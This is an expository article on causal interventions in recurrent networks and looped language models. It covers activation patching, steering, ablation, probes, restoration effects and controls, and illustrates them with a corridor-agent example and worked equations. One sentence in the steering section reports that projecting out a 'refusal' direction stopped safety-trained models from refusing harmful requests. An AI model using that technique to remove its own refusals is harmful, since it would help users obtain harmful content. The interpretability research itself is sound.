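# Causal interventions across time steps in recurrent networks

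## Recurrent networks and the three kinds of intervention

A recurrent neural network processes its input in steps, applying the same computation at each one. Between steps it keeps a set of numbers, called its hidden state, which the next step uses as part of its input. Recurrent networks were the standard tool for translation and speech recognition in the mid-2010s, before transformers, which process all the words of a passage in parallel, replaced them. They are still used in game-playing agents, and some language models now use recurrence too, by running the same layers several times before producing a word or by passing hidden vectors forward instead of writing out their reasoning. In a causal intervention on a recurrent network, a researcher changes part of the hidden state while the network runs and compares what the network does afterwards with what it would have done otherwise.

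An imaginary agent enters a corridor, where a lamp shows green or red at step 1. The agent then walks past bare grey walls until step 41, where the corridor forks, and it turns left if the lamp was green and right if it was red. The image at step 41 is identical in both cases, so the information that determines the turn must be in the hidden state, perhaps a few hundred numbers that the network has rewritten forty times since the lamp went out of view. A researcher would like to know which of those numbers hold the colour, at which steps they hold it, and whether the turn depends on them.

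### The update and its unrolling

Two equations describe the whole class of networks:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y_t = g(h_t).$$

The subscript $t$ counts recurrent steps, each of which is one application of the repeated computation. The input at step $t$ is $x_t$ (for the agent, a camera frame), and the hidden state after that step is $h_t$. The initial state $h_0$ is often all zeros. The update $f$ combines the old state with the new input, and the readout $g$ turns the state into an output $y_t$, such as a score for turning left and a score for turning right. The functions $f$ and $g$ have no subscript because the network uses the same trained weights at every step.

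Unrolling means drawing each recurrent step as a separate stage. Over four steps the picture is a chain:

```
      x1       x2       x3       x4
      ↓        ↓        ↓        ↓
h0 →  h1   →   h2   →   h3   →   h4
      ↓        ↓        ↓        ↓
      y1       y2       y3       y4
```

The last output is $y_4 = g(f(f(f(f(h_0, x_1), x_2), x_3), x_4))$. The first input, $x_1$, affects $y_4$ only through $h_1$, $h_2$, $h_3$ and $h_4$ in turn. Unrolling also removes the loop from the diagram, which makes the usual causal tools applicable. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) treats a transformer as a directed graph without cycles, in which a researcher can overwrite the value at any node and recompute everything downstream. An unrolled recurrent network is the same type of graph, but it is long and repeats the same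 structure at each time step.

The contents of $h_t$ depend on the architecture. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) lists three forms: a single vector of fixed size, a fixed-size matrix (in models with linear attention), and the key-value cache of a standard transformer, which stores vectors for every earlier token and grows with the text. The equations above hold only if $h_t$ includes everything that the network carries forward. Replacing one vector while leaving a cache of older vectors in place changes only part of the state, and the rest may still contain the original information.

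### What one step can be

The same equation covers five rather different situations.

| One recurrent step | What happens | New input from outside? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a token | The network takes in the next word or word-piece | Yes |
| Acting in an environment | The agent receives an observation and chooses an action | Yes, and it depends on earlier actions |
| Internal tick | The agent's network runs again before it acts | No, the observation stays the same |
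| Latent thought | A language model's last hidden vector becomes its next input, in place of a word | No |
| Loop | A language model runs the same block of layers again on the same text | No |

Zhu and colleagues sort language models in a similar way. Their "vertical" recurrence reapplies layers to deepen the computation at one point in the text, and their "horizontal" recurrence carries a state along the sequence. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) uses the same two axes and adds that, on the horizontal axis, a model either carries its reasoning forward in a latent state or has to reconstruct it at each new position by attending to earlier ones.

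Latent thoughts are the least familiar case. In Coconut, which *BDH-CQ* (2026) credits as the seminal demonstration of the idea in a language model, training gradually replaces written reasoning steps with hidden vectors fed back as input. People can't read these vectors the way they can read a written chain of thought. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a written token can hold about 15 bits and the vector that replaces it about 40,960 (2,560 numbers of 16 bits each), though a model may use only a little of that capacity.

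When a researcher alters an agent's state and the agent takes a different action, the next observation changes too, and from then on the altered run differs from the original in its inputs as well as its state. Ticks, latent thoughts and loops avoid this complication because no new input arrives during them. Some looped models, however, use input injection, which feeds the same encoded input $e$ into the network at every recurrent step, so that the update becomes $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, e)$. Such a network can recompute content that an experimenter has just removed.

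One kind of step can also occur inside another. A looped language model runs several loops for each token, so "step 3" could mean the third loop or the third token. A description of an experiment has to give both the loop number and the token number.

### Patching, steering and ablation

All three interventions overwrite some of the state at a chosen step. They differ in where the new values come from.

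- Activation patching copies them from another run: $h_t^{\text{base}} \leftarrow h_t^{\text{source}}$.
- Steering adds a chosen direction $d$, scaled by a strength $\alpha$: $h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha d$.
- Ablation removes content: $h_t \leftarrow 0$, or $h_t \leftarrow \bar{h}$ with $\bar{h}$ an average state, or $h_t \leftarrow h_t - (h_t \cdot u)\,u$, which deletes whatever lies along one direction $u$ of length one.

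The formulas show the whole state for brevity, but in practice researchers usually patch or ablate only part of it. Patching the whole state is uninformative because the update equation guarantees the result in any deterministic network. Suppose the base run (the run to be altered) had a red lamp and the source run (the run that supplies the values) had a green one. If the entire state at step 20 is copied from source to base and the same grey frames follow, the agent must turn left, as it did in the source run, because everything after step 20 depends on the past only through $h_{20}$. Copying only thirty of the state's three hundred numbers is informative because the agent could turn either way.

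Patching came to recurrent networks with conventions worked out largely on transformers. The stock example, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe, uses three runs. The clean run takes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and answers "Paris"; the corrupted run takes "The Colosseum is in"; the patched run takes the Colosseum prompt again, with one internal value restored from the clean run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", the restored value carries something that distinguishes the two prompts. To measure how far it moves, researchers pick a number $m$ that summarises the behaviour and compute

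$$\text{patching score} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. In the corridor example, let $m$ be the agent's score for left minus its score for right at step 41. If $m$ is +5 in the green run, −3 in the red run, and +3 in the red run with thirty patched numbers, the patching score is (3 + 3)/(5 + 3), or 0.75. Zhang and Nanda recommend using the difference between the raw scores of two answers, as here, rather than the probability of one answer, because probability can miss components that work against the behaviour.

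*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) applies the formula to a network that predicts numbers from tables. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) applies it to Mamba, a language model that carries a recurrent state, and takes the absolute value of the denominator to handle prompts that the model gets wrong. Scores can fall below 0 or above 1. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, reads such values as a sign that the patched site interacts nonlinearly with the rest of the computation. Zhao also asks for a clean-corrupted gap that is not too small. Dividing by a number near zero turns noise into a large score.

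The direction of copying determines what a patch tests. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish denoising, which copies clean values into a corrupted run to test whether they suffice to restore a behaviour, from noising, which copies corrupted values into a clean run to test whether the behaviour needs the clean ones. The two tests can give different results. Suppose the agent stores the lamp's colour in two places and either is enough to produce the turn. Noising one place then changes nothing, because the other still holds the right colour, and this could be misread as evidence that neither place matters. Denoising either place restores the turn, which shows that both matter. If the turn instead requires the two places to agree, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one doesn't restore it.

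This is a special case of a broader problem. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) derive the quantity that patching estimates and find that it mixes a component's own effect with terms that depend on the state of other components. In a well-studied circuit of GPT-2, a small transformer language model, these terms hid the effects of some components and inflated those of others. A single score for one part of the state therefore depends on what the rest of the state contained at the time.

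Patching has a clear advantage over ablation because the experimenter chooses what varies. The thirty numbers may hold the lamp's colour along with the agent's speed and its distance from the wall. Setting them to zero destroys all of that, so if the agent then walks into the wall, the experimenter learns little about the lamp. Patching from a source run that differs only in the lamp leaves speed and distance unchanged. Replacing the numbers with averages is somewhat less disruptive than setting them to zero (Heimersheim and Nanda call zero a value with no special meaning), but in a recurrent network the experimenter must also decide what to average over. The mean state at step 20 across many runs can differ greatly from the mean over all steps.

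Researchers often obtain a steering direction by averaging the states from each of two contrasting sets of inputs and subtracting one average from the other. Ferrando and colleagues report that, in transformers, subtracting multiples of a "sentiment" direction made a model write text of the opposite sentiment, and projecting out a "refusal" direction (the third form of ablation above) stopped safety-trained models from refusing harmful requests. Successful steering is weaker evidence about how a network normally operates than it looks. As Zhao observes, the added vector can bypass the computation that would ordinarily have produced the feature, and a large vector can push the network into states it never reaches on its own.

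### Probes, and what they leave open

A probe is a separate, simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a chosen quantity from the hidden state. For the corridor, they would record $h_{20}$ over a few thousand walks, label each with the colour of the lamp, fit a classifier on most of the walks and check its accuracy on the rest. High accuracy shows that the colour is readable at step 20, meaning that an observer can decode it, but does not show that it is usable, meaning that it drives the network's later computation.

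A probe can predict the lamp's colour accurately even if the agent doesn't use the colour to choose its turn. The probe may have learned the task itself from scraps of correlated information, which is why some researchers also train a probe on randomised labels for comparison. Or it may have found a proxy. If the agent tends to drift towards the left wall after a green lamp, a classifier could recover the colour from the agent's position, and altering the position would not affect the turn. The state may also carry the colour in numbers that don't influence the action scores. Ferrando and colleagues make the general point that an accurate probe establishes a correlation between representation and label but gives no evidence that the model uses the information.

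Probes combine well with interventions because a linear probe defines the direction in state space along which its prediction changes fastest, and a researcher can steer along that direction or project it out. If the agent then starts turning the wrong way, the probe found something the network uses. If the agent still turns the right way, the colour may be driving the turn from another part of the state that the probe missed.

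### Why an intervention must name its step

In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own weights and runs once for each token. An experimenter identifies a patch by its location, typically a layer and a position in the text, and *PatchLens* (2026) describes the usual practice as a sweep over layers, positions and pairs of prompts. An attention layer at position 41 can draw on the word at position 1 without going through the positions in between.

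The colour signal of the agent in the corridor has to persist through every application of $f$ on the way, and every component of $f$ runs forty-one times. The instruction "patch unit 17" is therefore incomplete, because patching it at step 20, at steps 20 to 30, or at every step are different experiments. The same applies to language models with recurrent parts. Ouro, a looped model, runs its 48 layers four times, so "layer 20" refers to four places in a chain of 192 layer applications. For models with latent thoughts, *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) labels each patch by its layer and a position or phase of processing. The source step and the base step can also differ. Copying a state from step 10 of one run into step 30 of another tests whether the network stores the content in the same form at both times.

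The steps of a recurrent network are not interchangeable, even though they share weights. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) studied small looped transformers that had to follow a path through a graph for eight hops. Within one trained network, the decoded answer advanced mostly one node per loop on some walks and mostly two per loop on others. The weights were identical throughout, but the state entering each loop varied. They also steered a lightly fine-tuned Ouro on a puzzle about who holds a letter after a series of handovers, which raised its score on eight-handover questions from 0 to 251 correct out of 256. Copying only the attention patterns (the weightings that set how much each position draws on the others) of sixteen selected heads from the steered run into the fourth loop of the unsteered run gave 248 correct answers. Copying patterns from the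 wrong loop gave zero. The number of steps an intervention covers also matters. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), a change held in place through all of Ouro's remaining loops had a clearly larger effect than the same change confined to any single loop.

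## What changing the state at one step measures

A researcher changes thirty numbers in the corridor agent's state at step 20 and then runs the agent without further changes. The altered $h_{20}$ changes $h_{21}$, which changes $h_{22}$, and so on up to the fork at step 41. Units that the researcher never touched also change along the way, and they can affect the turn too. The resulting difference in the final action scores is the intervention's total effect, which includes its effects by every route through the later states. This total can be zero even if the intervention had large effects that cancelled or faded. If the total is large, it may still come mostly from units outside the original thirty. To isolate a single route, the researcher would have to hold all the other units at their original values at every later step, which is a much larger intervention.

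### How a small change travels

For small changes, calculus gives the total effect. The Jacobian of a step is a table of slopes: the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which number $i$ of the new state changes when number $j$ of the old state does. For a state of 300 numbers it has 90,000 entries. If the researcher changes the state at step $t$ by a small amount $\Delta h_t$, the output at a later step $T$ changes by approximately

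$$\Delta y_T \approx \frac{\partial g}{\partial h_T}\, J_T\, J_{T-1} \cdots J_{t+1}\, \Delta h_t, \qquad J_s = \frac{\partial f(h_{s-1}, x_s)}{\partial h_{s-1}}.$$

From right to left, each Jacobian carries the change forward by one step, and the derivatives of the readout $g$ convert the resulting change in state at step $T$ into a change in output. The estimate is "first-order" because it treats the network as linear near the base run.

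The slopes depend on the state and input at each step, so the same push at step 20 can matter on one walk and vanish on another. The effect also depends on the push's direction. If a network fully preserves a push along one direction but halves a push along another at every step, then after 20 steps the second push has shrunk to about a millionth of its original size. A random push in a 300-number state typically has about 6% of its length along any given direction (one divided by the square root of 300), so most of it may lie along directions in which pushes shrink quickly.

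### Two worked examples

The arithmetic is easiest to follow when the state is a single number. Let

$$h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + x_t.$$

The Jacobian is 0.9 at every step, whatever the state and the input, so here the first-order estimate is exact. A push of 1 leaves 0.9 after one step, 0.81 after two, and $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$ after twenty. If the researcher instead adds 1 at each of twenty consecutive steps, the remainders pile up:

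$$1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \cdots + 0.9^{19} = \frac{1 - 0.9^{20}}{1 - 0.9} \approx 8.8.$$

With further pushes the total would approach 10. A steering strength that seems modest at one step can therefore displace the state almost nine times as far when the researcher applies it at twenty steps in a row.

This network forgets every push at the same rate. Many trained networks behave more like a switch, and the smallest example of a switch is

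$$h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1}),$$

where tanh is an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. The state rests at about +0.957 or −0.957, since the update maps each of these values to itself. Zero also maps to itself, but the slightest displacement from zero grows. Starting from the upper rest point, a push of −0.8 and a push of −1.1 have these consequences:

| Steps after the push | State after a push of −0.8 | State after a push of −1.1 |
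|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | −0.14 |
| 1 | 0.30 | −0.28 |
| 2 | 0.54 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0.80 | −0.77 |
| 4 | 0.92 | −0.91 |
| 5 | 0.95 | −0.95 |

The network undoes the smaller push within about five steps. The larger push carries the state past zero, and the state then continues to the lower rest point and stays there.

The first-order estimate misses this. At the upper rest point the slope of the update is about 0.17, so the product of Jacobians predicts that any push shrinks to about a sixth of its size at each step, and that only about −0.0001 of the −1.1 push remains after five steps. The true difference is −1.9. The state would therefore get a very low score from a slope-based method, even though its sign determines the later states. Ferrando and colleagues list this problem, called saturation, among the faults of methods that score inputs by gradients. One repair, integrated gradients,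 adds up the slopes along a straight path from a baseline to the actual value. A path from −0.957 to +0.957 recovers the whole difference because it crosses the steep region around zero.

Steele, Weinberger and colleagues (2026), in *Modifying causal models to distinguish between transient and lasting causal effects*, generalize the contrast to systems of differential equations. They argue that changing the value of a state variable can make the system reach the same equilibrium sooner, reach it later, or settle into a different equilibrium that its existing equations already allowed. They call the first two kinds of effect transient. A conventional estimate measures the effect at a single time, so it can't distinguish a transient effect from a lasting one. In the example above, the push of −0.8 changes the state by −0.65 after one step, but by less than 0.01 in magnitude after five. A report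 of an effect in a recurrent network therefore needs to give both the step of the intervention and the step of the measurement, and preferably the effect at every step between them.

### Why copying the complete state proves little

As the corridor agent example showed, patching the complete state must succeed if the later inputs match. This is true however the network stores the lamp's colour, and even if the network is untrained and has random weights.

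Copying the complete state is still a useful way to check that the researcher has accounted for everything that affects later steps. If the base run doesn't follow the source run after the copy, the researcher has missed something the network carries forward (such as a cache of older vectors), the later inputs differ (as an agent's observations may), or the run involves random sampling.

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, encountered the same tautology in a system whose state is ordinary text. He fed the output of a language model, gpt-4o-mini, back to it as input for 30 steps, injected foreign text at one step, and recorded whether the loop switched, meaning that it ended in a different cluster of outputs from an undisturbed run. In one version, each new output replaced all earlier text, so the injected text became the entire next state and nearly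 every run switched. When Kaplanski showed the model the foreign text for a single generation without storing it as the state, only 12–32% of runs switched. The difference of 60 to 80 percentage points came from the rule for updating the text.

Partial patches avoid the tautology, but larger ones come closer to it. If copying all 300 numbers guarantees success, copying 250 of them may come close to guaranteeing it. A researcher can allow for this by plotting the patching score against patch size and comparing the chosen numbers with random subsets of the same size. If thirty chosen numbers score 0.75 and thirty random ones score 0.05, the difference is evidence that the effect is localized in the chosen thirty. The researcher can also try the reverse patch, which copies everything except the thirty. If the agent still turns as it did in the base run, the rest of the source run's state can't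 produce the source run's turn without those thirty values.

### How later steps undo a change

Restoration, in which later steps recompute content that an experimenter has removed or replaced, can come about by two routes. One runs through the input. Take a network with input injection and a one-number state,

$$h_t = 0.2\,h_{t-1} + 0.8\,e,$$

where the encoded input $e$ is +1 for a green lamp and −1 for a red one, and the readout reports the sign of $h_t$. In a green run the state settles at +1. The researcher overwrites it with −1, taken from a red run, and the output turns red at once. One step later the state is back to 0.6, then 0.92, then 0.98. By the time the researcher looks at the final answer, the patch has had no effect on it, although the readout depends on this one number and on nothing else.

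In this case the researcher copied the complete state, but the base run still did not follow the source. A complete copy guarantees that it will only if the later inputs are the same in both runs, and here the network received $e = +1$ again at every step. A complete-state patch can therefore be informative in networks with input injection, because it shows whether the stored state or the re-supplied input determines the answer.

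A network can also recover from a patch by using copies that the patch didn't change. Suppose an agent stores the lamp's colour in three units, and each step sets all three to the colour that most of them held before. If we patch one unit from green to red, the next step resets it to green because the other two are still green. If we patch two units at the same step, all three become red and stay red. This kind of recovery doesn't need an input to supply the colour again, only a surviving copy and an update that spreads it back.

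Widening the patch to cover more of the state prevents recovery from copies, even if the patch lasts a single step. The network can still recompute the content from the input unless the researcher also changes the injected input or renews the patch at every step. By trying both remedies, the researcher can find out which route the network uses. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* describes a trained model, Ouro, whose later loops re-derive content from the raw context and partly restore the original answer.

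Changing a recurrent network's state at one step can leave its answer unchanged even if the network uses the content that was changed. The network may use and repair that content at every step, it may have already used the content before the patch, or the change may have decayed before it could matter. A null result therefore can't be interpreted by the usual rule for methods that delete a word from a model's input, which Ferrando and colleagues describe as inferring that the word had no influence if the probability of the answer does not change. The philosopher Weinberger gives a similar example in *Intervening and Letting Go*. In a room with a thermostat, turning on an oven may raise the temperature five minutes later but not an hour later, so someone who checked only after an hour would wrongly conclude that the oven had no effect.

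Recording the run between the patch and the answer resolves much of the ambiguity. At each step, the researcher subtracts the base run's state from the patched run's and reads the output if the network produces one. A difference that changes the next output and then disappears suggests restoration or decay. A difference that persists to the end without affecting any output suggests that the patched content was readable but not usable, at least on that input.

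### One-step and sustained interventions

A sustained intervention repeats the change at every step over some stretch of the unrolled network. *Causal models for dynamical systems* (Peters, Bauer and Pfister, 2020), which deals with differential equations, allows two kinds of intervention on a variable, replacing its starting value or replacing the equation that governs its change. Holding the variable at a constant $c$ requires both, with the starting value set to $c$ and the rate of change set to zero. A sustained intervention on a recurrent network likewise replaces part of the update rule. A one-step patch resembles a new starting value, because the network then runs on its own update rule and does what it would do from that state.

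*From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (2013) defines the standard "perfect" intervention as one that holds a variable at a fixed value for all time. *From Deterministic ODEs to Dynamic Structural Causal Models* (Rubenstein, Bongers and colleagues, 2016) extends this to values that vary over time, so the experimenter sets the variable's whole trajectory. Both interventions cut every arrow into the variable, including the one from its own past. A sustained patch therefore overcomes restoration, because even if the network recomputes the original content, the next write replaces it. But the experiment then no longer tests whether the network can retain the patched content, since the experimenter supplies that content at every step.

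Steering and clamping have different effects when sustained over many steps. In the first worked example, adding 1 at each of twenty steps raised the state by 8.8. Clamping the state at 1 above its original course for the same twenty steps raises it by exactly 1, because each write replaces what the previous one left. In the switch, a single push has to exceed 0.957 in size to flip the state, but a push of −0.3 repeated at every step takes it past zero at the twelfth push. With repeated pushes of −0.25, the state sinks to about 0.55, stays there, and returns to 0.957 when the pushing stops. So when researchers compare one-step with sustained steering "at the same strength", the total amounts added are very different.

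The effects of single pushes also need not add up to the effect of the series. Two pushes of −0.8 at consecutive steps flip the switch (the first leaves 0.16, the update raises this to 0.30, and the second takes it to −0.50), although the network would undo either one alone. Medical statistics has a vocabulary for this, developed for patients who receive treatment repeatedly. Vansteelandt and Joffe (2014), in *Structural Nested Models and G-estimation*, describe models of the effect of one "blip" of treatment: the change in later average outcomes when a patient receives a given dose at one time and then no further treatment, with the earlier treatment history left as it was. For two doses $a_1$ and $a_2$ and an outcome $Y$,

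$$Y(a_1, a_2) - Y(0,0) = \big[Y(a_1, 0) - Y(0,0)\big] + \big[Y(a_1, a_2) - Y(a_1, 0)\big].$$

If the two pushes are the doses and the final state is the outcome, the first bracket is 0 and the second is −1.915. The second push therefore accounts for the whole flip, but only because the first came before it. *DeepBlip* (2025) relies on the general theorem that accumulating such effects over time gives the outcome of an entire sequence. Most of the statistical difficulty in this literature comes from doctors choosing doses in response to a patient's condition. An experimenter who sets the values in a network doesn't have that problem and can apply the definitions directly, by adding the pushes one at a time and keeping the earlier ones in place.

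The main drawback of a sustained intervention is that it can force behaviour the network would never otherwise produce. Weinberger argues that holding a variable fixed and letting it vary can yield two different causal systems, neither more correct than the other. For example, heating a gas in a rigid container raises its pressure, whereas heating it under a movable piston raises its volume, and the pressure returns to the level set by the weight on the piston. *Homeostasis and Causal Control* (2025) applies this argument to regulators such as the Watt governor, which lets less steam into an engine as the engine speeds up. Fixing the engine's speed from outside would destroy the governor's function, because the governor works by responding to changes in speed. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) gives a simpler example, in which a pole balanced on a moving cart falls if the cart is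 fixed in place.

Holding the cart at any constant position would cause the fall, so the fall isn't evidence about the particular position the experimenter picked. Similarly, if a unit in a recurrent network counts steps or tracks a changing distance, holding it constant at any value may disrupt the agent. A researcher who tries only the "red lamp" value could mistake this disruption for an effect of the colour.

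Continuing to write source values up to step 41 can also mislead, because the readout computes the answer from the last state written, and that write alone may produce the turn. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) reports a relevant comparison, though across the layers of ordinary transformers rather than across recurrent steps. The researchers gave two language models prompts with ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, with the answers either correctly paired or shuffled. They then copied the hidden vector at the prompt's last token from the correct prompt into the shuffled one. Copying it at one layer and every later layer produced the target answer on all 64 test prompts. Copying it at only the one layer gave 1.4% of that effect in Qwen and −1.5% in Llama, where the effect was indistinguishable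 from zero. But the repeated patch included the last layer, whose vector at that position determines the model's next word, so it was almost certain to succeed. Shih and colleagues use it as a reference level. They note that, despite the null result at one layer, the models may keep the task elsewhere, spread it over several positions, or construct it in later layers.

A useful compromise is to sustain the intervention for several steps, then stop it some steps before the network answers. If the changed behaviour persists after the intervention stops, the network is maintaining the new content itself. If the behaviour lapses, the network either restored the old content or could not maintain the new content.

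### Unnatural states

An intervention can take a network far from its ordinary states. The steering vectors that worked best for Shih and colleagues were 77 times as long as the typical difference between the shuffled and the correct prompt in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. At that length, they produced 54% of the reference effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama. When scaled down to the length of the typical difference, they produced 0.7% and 1.7%. The vectors changed the answer without reproducing the state that the models reach when they perform the task.

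A patch uses values from real runs, but the combined state may be impossible. If 30 numbers come from a run in which the agent hugs the left wall and the other 270 come from a run in which it walks down the middle, the state can describe an agent in two places at once. Choosing source and base runs that differ only in the lamp reduces the mismatch. Letting the network run for several more steps also helps. Many networks quickly return to their usual range of states, and an effect that lasts beyond that return is less likely to come from the initial shock. Steele and colleagues use a stricter criterion, under which an intervention has no effect on a system's dynamics if the altered course matches one that the undisturbed system could have followed from another starting point. To apply this to a network, a researcher can look for an ordinary run that the patched run joins after a few steps.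 If there is one, the intervention has probably moved the network from one natural course to another.

### Matching steps between two runs

Copying the state from step 20 of the source run into step 20 of the base run assumes that both runs are at the same stage of the task. If the source agent paused at the entrance, it may be ten steps behind, and the patch transfers that lag along with the lamp's colour. Researchers can instead match the runs by stage, for example by the distance left to the fork. Loop numbers can mislead in the same way in the small looped transformers that Wu and colleagues studied. If one run advances one node per loop and another advances two, the first is at node 4 after four loops and the second is at node 8.

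A delay can also be mistaken for a change in content. In one of Steele and colleagues' examples, a treatment on day 10 cuts a tumour's volume by 60%, returning it to its day 0 volume. The tumour then regrows along its original curve, ten days late. The treated and untreated tumours differ on any given day until both approach their limit, but their growth curves are identical after a ten-day shift. A patch from an earlier stage can likewise delay a network's computation without changing its content, so it is worth comparing the patched run with time-shifted copies of the base run before concluding that the patch altered what the network stores.

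### Controls

The simplest control is the self-patch, in which the researcher copies values from the base run into the same place in the same run. In a deterministic network the output must not change, and if it does, the code is writing to the wrong place or at the wrong moment. For a sustained intervention, the equivalent is to replay the base run's recorded values at every step. In freezing, the researcher captures a value at one step and writes it back after every later step. When the frozen value comes from the base run, any disruption comes from stopping the value's normal variation and not from inserting values from another run, so freezing identifies cases like the cart and the pole.

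If the run involves random sampling, the researcher needs to know how often undisturbed runs disagree with each other. In Kaplanski's text loops that appended all new text to the old, up to 67% of runs ended in a different cluster after an injection. But about 35% of paired runs did so without an injection, so the net effect was at most 32 percentage points.

Random directions of the same length test whether any change of that size would have had the same effect. They are a weak test on their own, since most random directions may have little effect on a network. Shih and colleagues also tried structured alternatives, including a steering vector built for a different task. In Llama, the intended vector's effect was 0.82 of the reference, and the others ranged from −0.32 to 0.09. In Qwen, the intended vector reached 0.54 and a random direction only 0.18, but three structured alternatives reached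 between 0.61 and 0.67, so the effect was not specific to the intended vector. For patches, the corresponding control is to patch from an unrelated run with the same lamp colour as the base but a different walk. If this also changes the turn, the colour was not responsible.

A stricter control tests whether the intervention wrote a new state or merely pushed the network towards an answer. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned language models to follow a series of moves through a system of eight positions, writing down the current position after each move. They then edited the hidden representation of one written position, without changing the visible text, and checked the model's next step. In two such systems, the model applied the next move to the edited position in 80% and 91% of cases, against about 2% for random edits of the same rank. When they changed the upcoming move, the model's next position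 changed accordingly. They also copied in the representation of a position from a different sequence, where another move had followed it. In the first system, the model applied the move in the current sequence 80% of the time and repeated the continuation from the source sequence the other 20%.

Recurrent networks suit this test because they keep receiving new inputs after the patch. In the corridor, a sign at step 30 could reverse the rule, so that red now means left. If the researcher has changed the agent's stored colour from green to red, the agent should then turn left. If the researcher has merely pushed the agent towards the right, it will turn right regardless of the sign.

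## Tracing behaviour to information stored many steps earlier

Suppose the corridor lamp lights up only at step 3 and the fork comes at step 40. An agent that turns the correct way has taken in the colour, kept some trace of it for 37 steps, and used that trace to choose an action. Tracing the turn back to the lamp means finding out when the colour entered the state, which part of the state carried it, and when the network used it. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. The colour may enter one group of units at step 3 and move to another at step 15. The network may use the colour as early as step 5, by converting "green" into a plan to turn left and keeping that plan until the fork, or it may keep the colour and use it only at the fork.

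### Why patching each step in turn gives a plateau

The obvious experiment is to copy the complete state from a green run into a red run at one step, see which way the agent turns, and repeat this for every step. At steps 1 and 2 the copy changes nothing, because the lamp hasn't lit yet and the two runs are identical. At every step from 3 to 40 it makes the agent turn left instead of right. After step 40 it can't change the turn, because the agent has already made it. Plotted against the step of the patch, the results form a plateau that starts when the inputs differ and ends when the agent acts, and the researcher could have predicted both edges beforehand. An agent that makes a plan at step 5 and an agent that waits for the fork to decide would give the same plot.

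Memory experiments on trained agents often have a similar limitation. *μVLA* (2026) reports on a robot-control model that carries 64 memory vectors from step to step. In one task, the robot sees a coloured cube until step 4 and then an empty table until step 9. At step 10 several cubes appear, and the robot has to find the one it saw earlier. Replacing the memory with random noise before every step reduced the success rate from 94% to 9%. The robot therefore needs its memory, but noise at every step disrupts storing the colour, keeping it and using it, so the experiment can't separate these effects.

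In a second test, they froze the memory at its value after the first step, when the cube was already in view. The robot still succeeded 36% of the time, against 4–9% for comparable models without memory, so the memory probably held some usable colour information by then. The rest of the loss could mean that more information arrives later, or that the memory has to keep changing to work. The researchers also measured how much the memory changed at each step and found spikes at step 5, when the cube disappears, and at step 10. Storage could plausibly end at step 5 and use begin at step 10, but a large change in the state need not involve the part that holds the colour.

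A drop in performance can also overstate how much a task requires stored information. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) describes an agent that compresses its earlier experience into a summary of four vectors. When the researchers reset the summary at every boundary between segments of experience, the agent did no better on a T-maze (a corridor with a cue at the start and a fork at the end) than one that always turns the same way. On two other tasks, it did well below a version trained without a summary, because it didn't fall back on the strategy that version had learned. Part of the drop on those two tasks therefore reflects the lack of a fallback.

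### Patching at one step and restoring at another

Patching only part of the state splits the plateau into shorter ranges of steps. Suppose the agent's state has three groups of units, A, B and C. Unknown to the researcher, the colour enters A at step 3, the update at step 15 moves it to B, and the action at step 40 depends on B, while C tracks the agent's position. Copying only A from the green run into the red run flips the turn if done at any step from 3 to 14, and copying only B flips it if done at any step from 15 to 40. These two sweeps are nearly enough to trace the colour through three groups, but with dozens of groups, several of which may hold the colour, sweeps don't show which later group depends on which earlier one.

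In a two-stage test, the researcher copies A at step 10, lets the network run, and at step 20 resets one group to its value at that step in the unaltered red run.

| Group reset at step 20 | Turn at step 40 |
|---|---|
| None | Left |
| A | Left |
| B | Right |
| C | Left |

Only resetting B cancels the patch, so the green content that was in A at step 10 reached the fork through B, the carrier at step 20. The first copy should cover only part of the state. If it covered the whole state, resetting B at step 20 would be the same as an ordinary patch of B from the red run into the green one.

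The researcher can also find when the network uses a group's content by resetting the patched group at different steps. Resetting A at any step from 11 to 14 cancels the patch made at step 10. Resetting it at step 15 or later doesn't, because the update at step 15 has already copied the green content into B. The earliest reset that fails therefore marks the step at which A's content reached the rest of the network. For B, every reset up to step 40 works, so nothing outside B has taken over its content before the agent acts. These resets don't show whether B holds a colour or a plan, but a test with a sign that reverses the rule could.

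Showing that A at step 10 affects B at step 20, and that B at step 20 affects the turn, doesn't establish that A affects the turn. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the example of a hiker who ducks because a boulder is rolling towards him and survives because he ducks, although the boulder isn't the cause of his survival. In a network, a change in A may alter B and also alter a third group that cancels B's effect on the action. Mueller notes that such chains can hold if the whole effect passes through a single bottleneck. The complete state of a recurrent network is such a bottleneck, but it is too coarse to show which part carried the information. The two-stage test avoids the problem by measuring the turn itself. The most similar method for transformers is path patching, which extends activation patching to several components along a route.

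### Two copies of the same information

Like noising, ablating one copy of the colour can have almost no effect while another copy survives. Suppose groups A and B both hold the colour from step 3 on, as +1 for green and −1 for red, and the agent's preference for left is

$$m = \tanh\big(3(a + b)\big).$$

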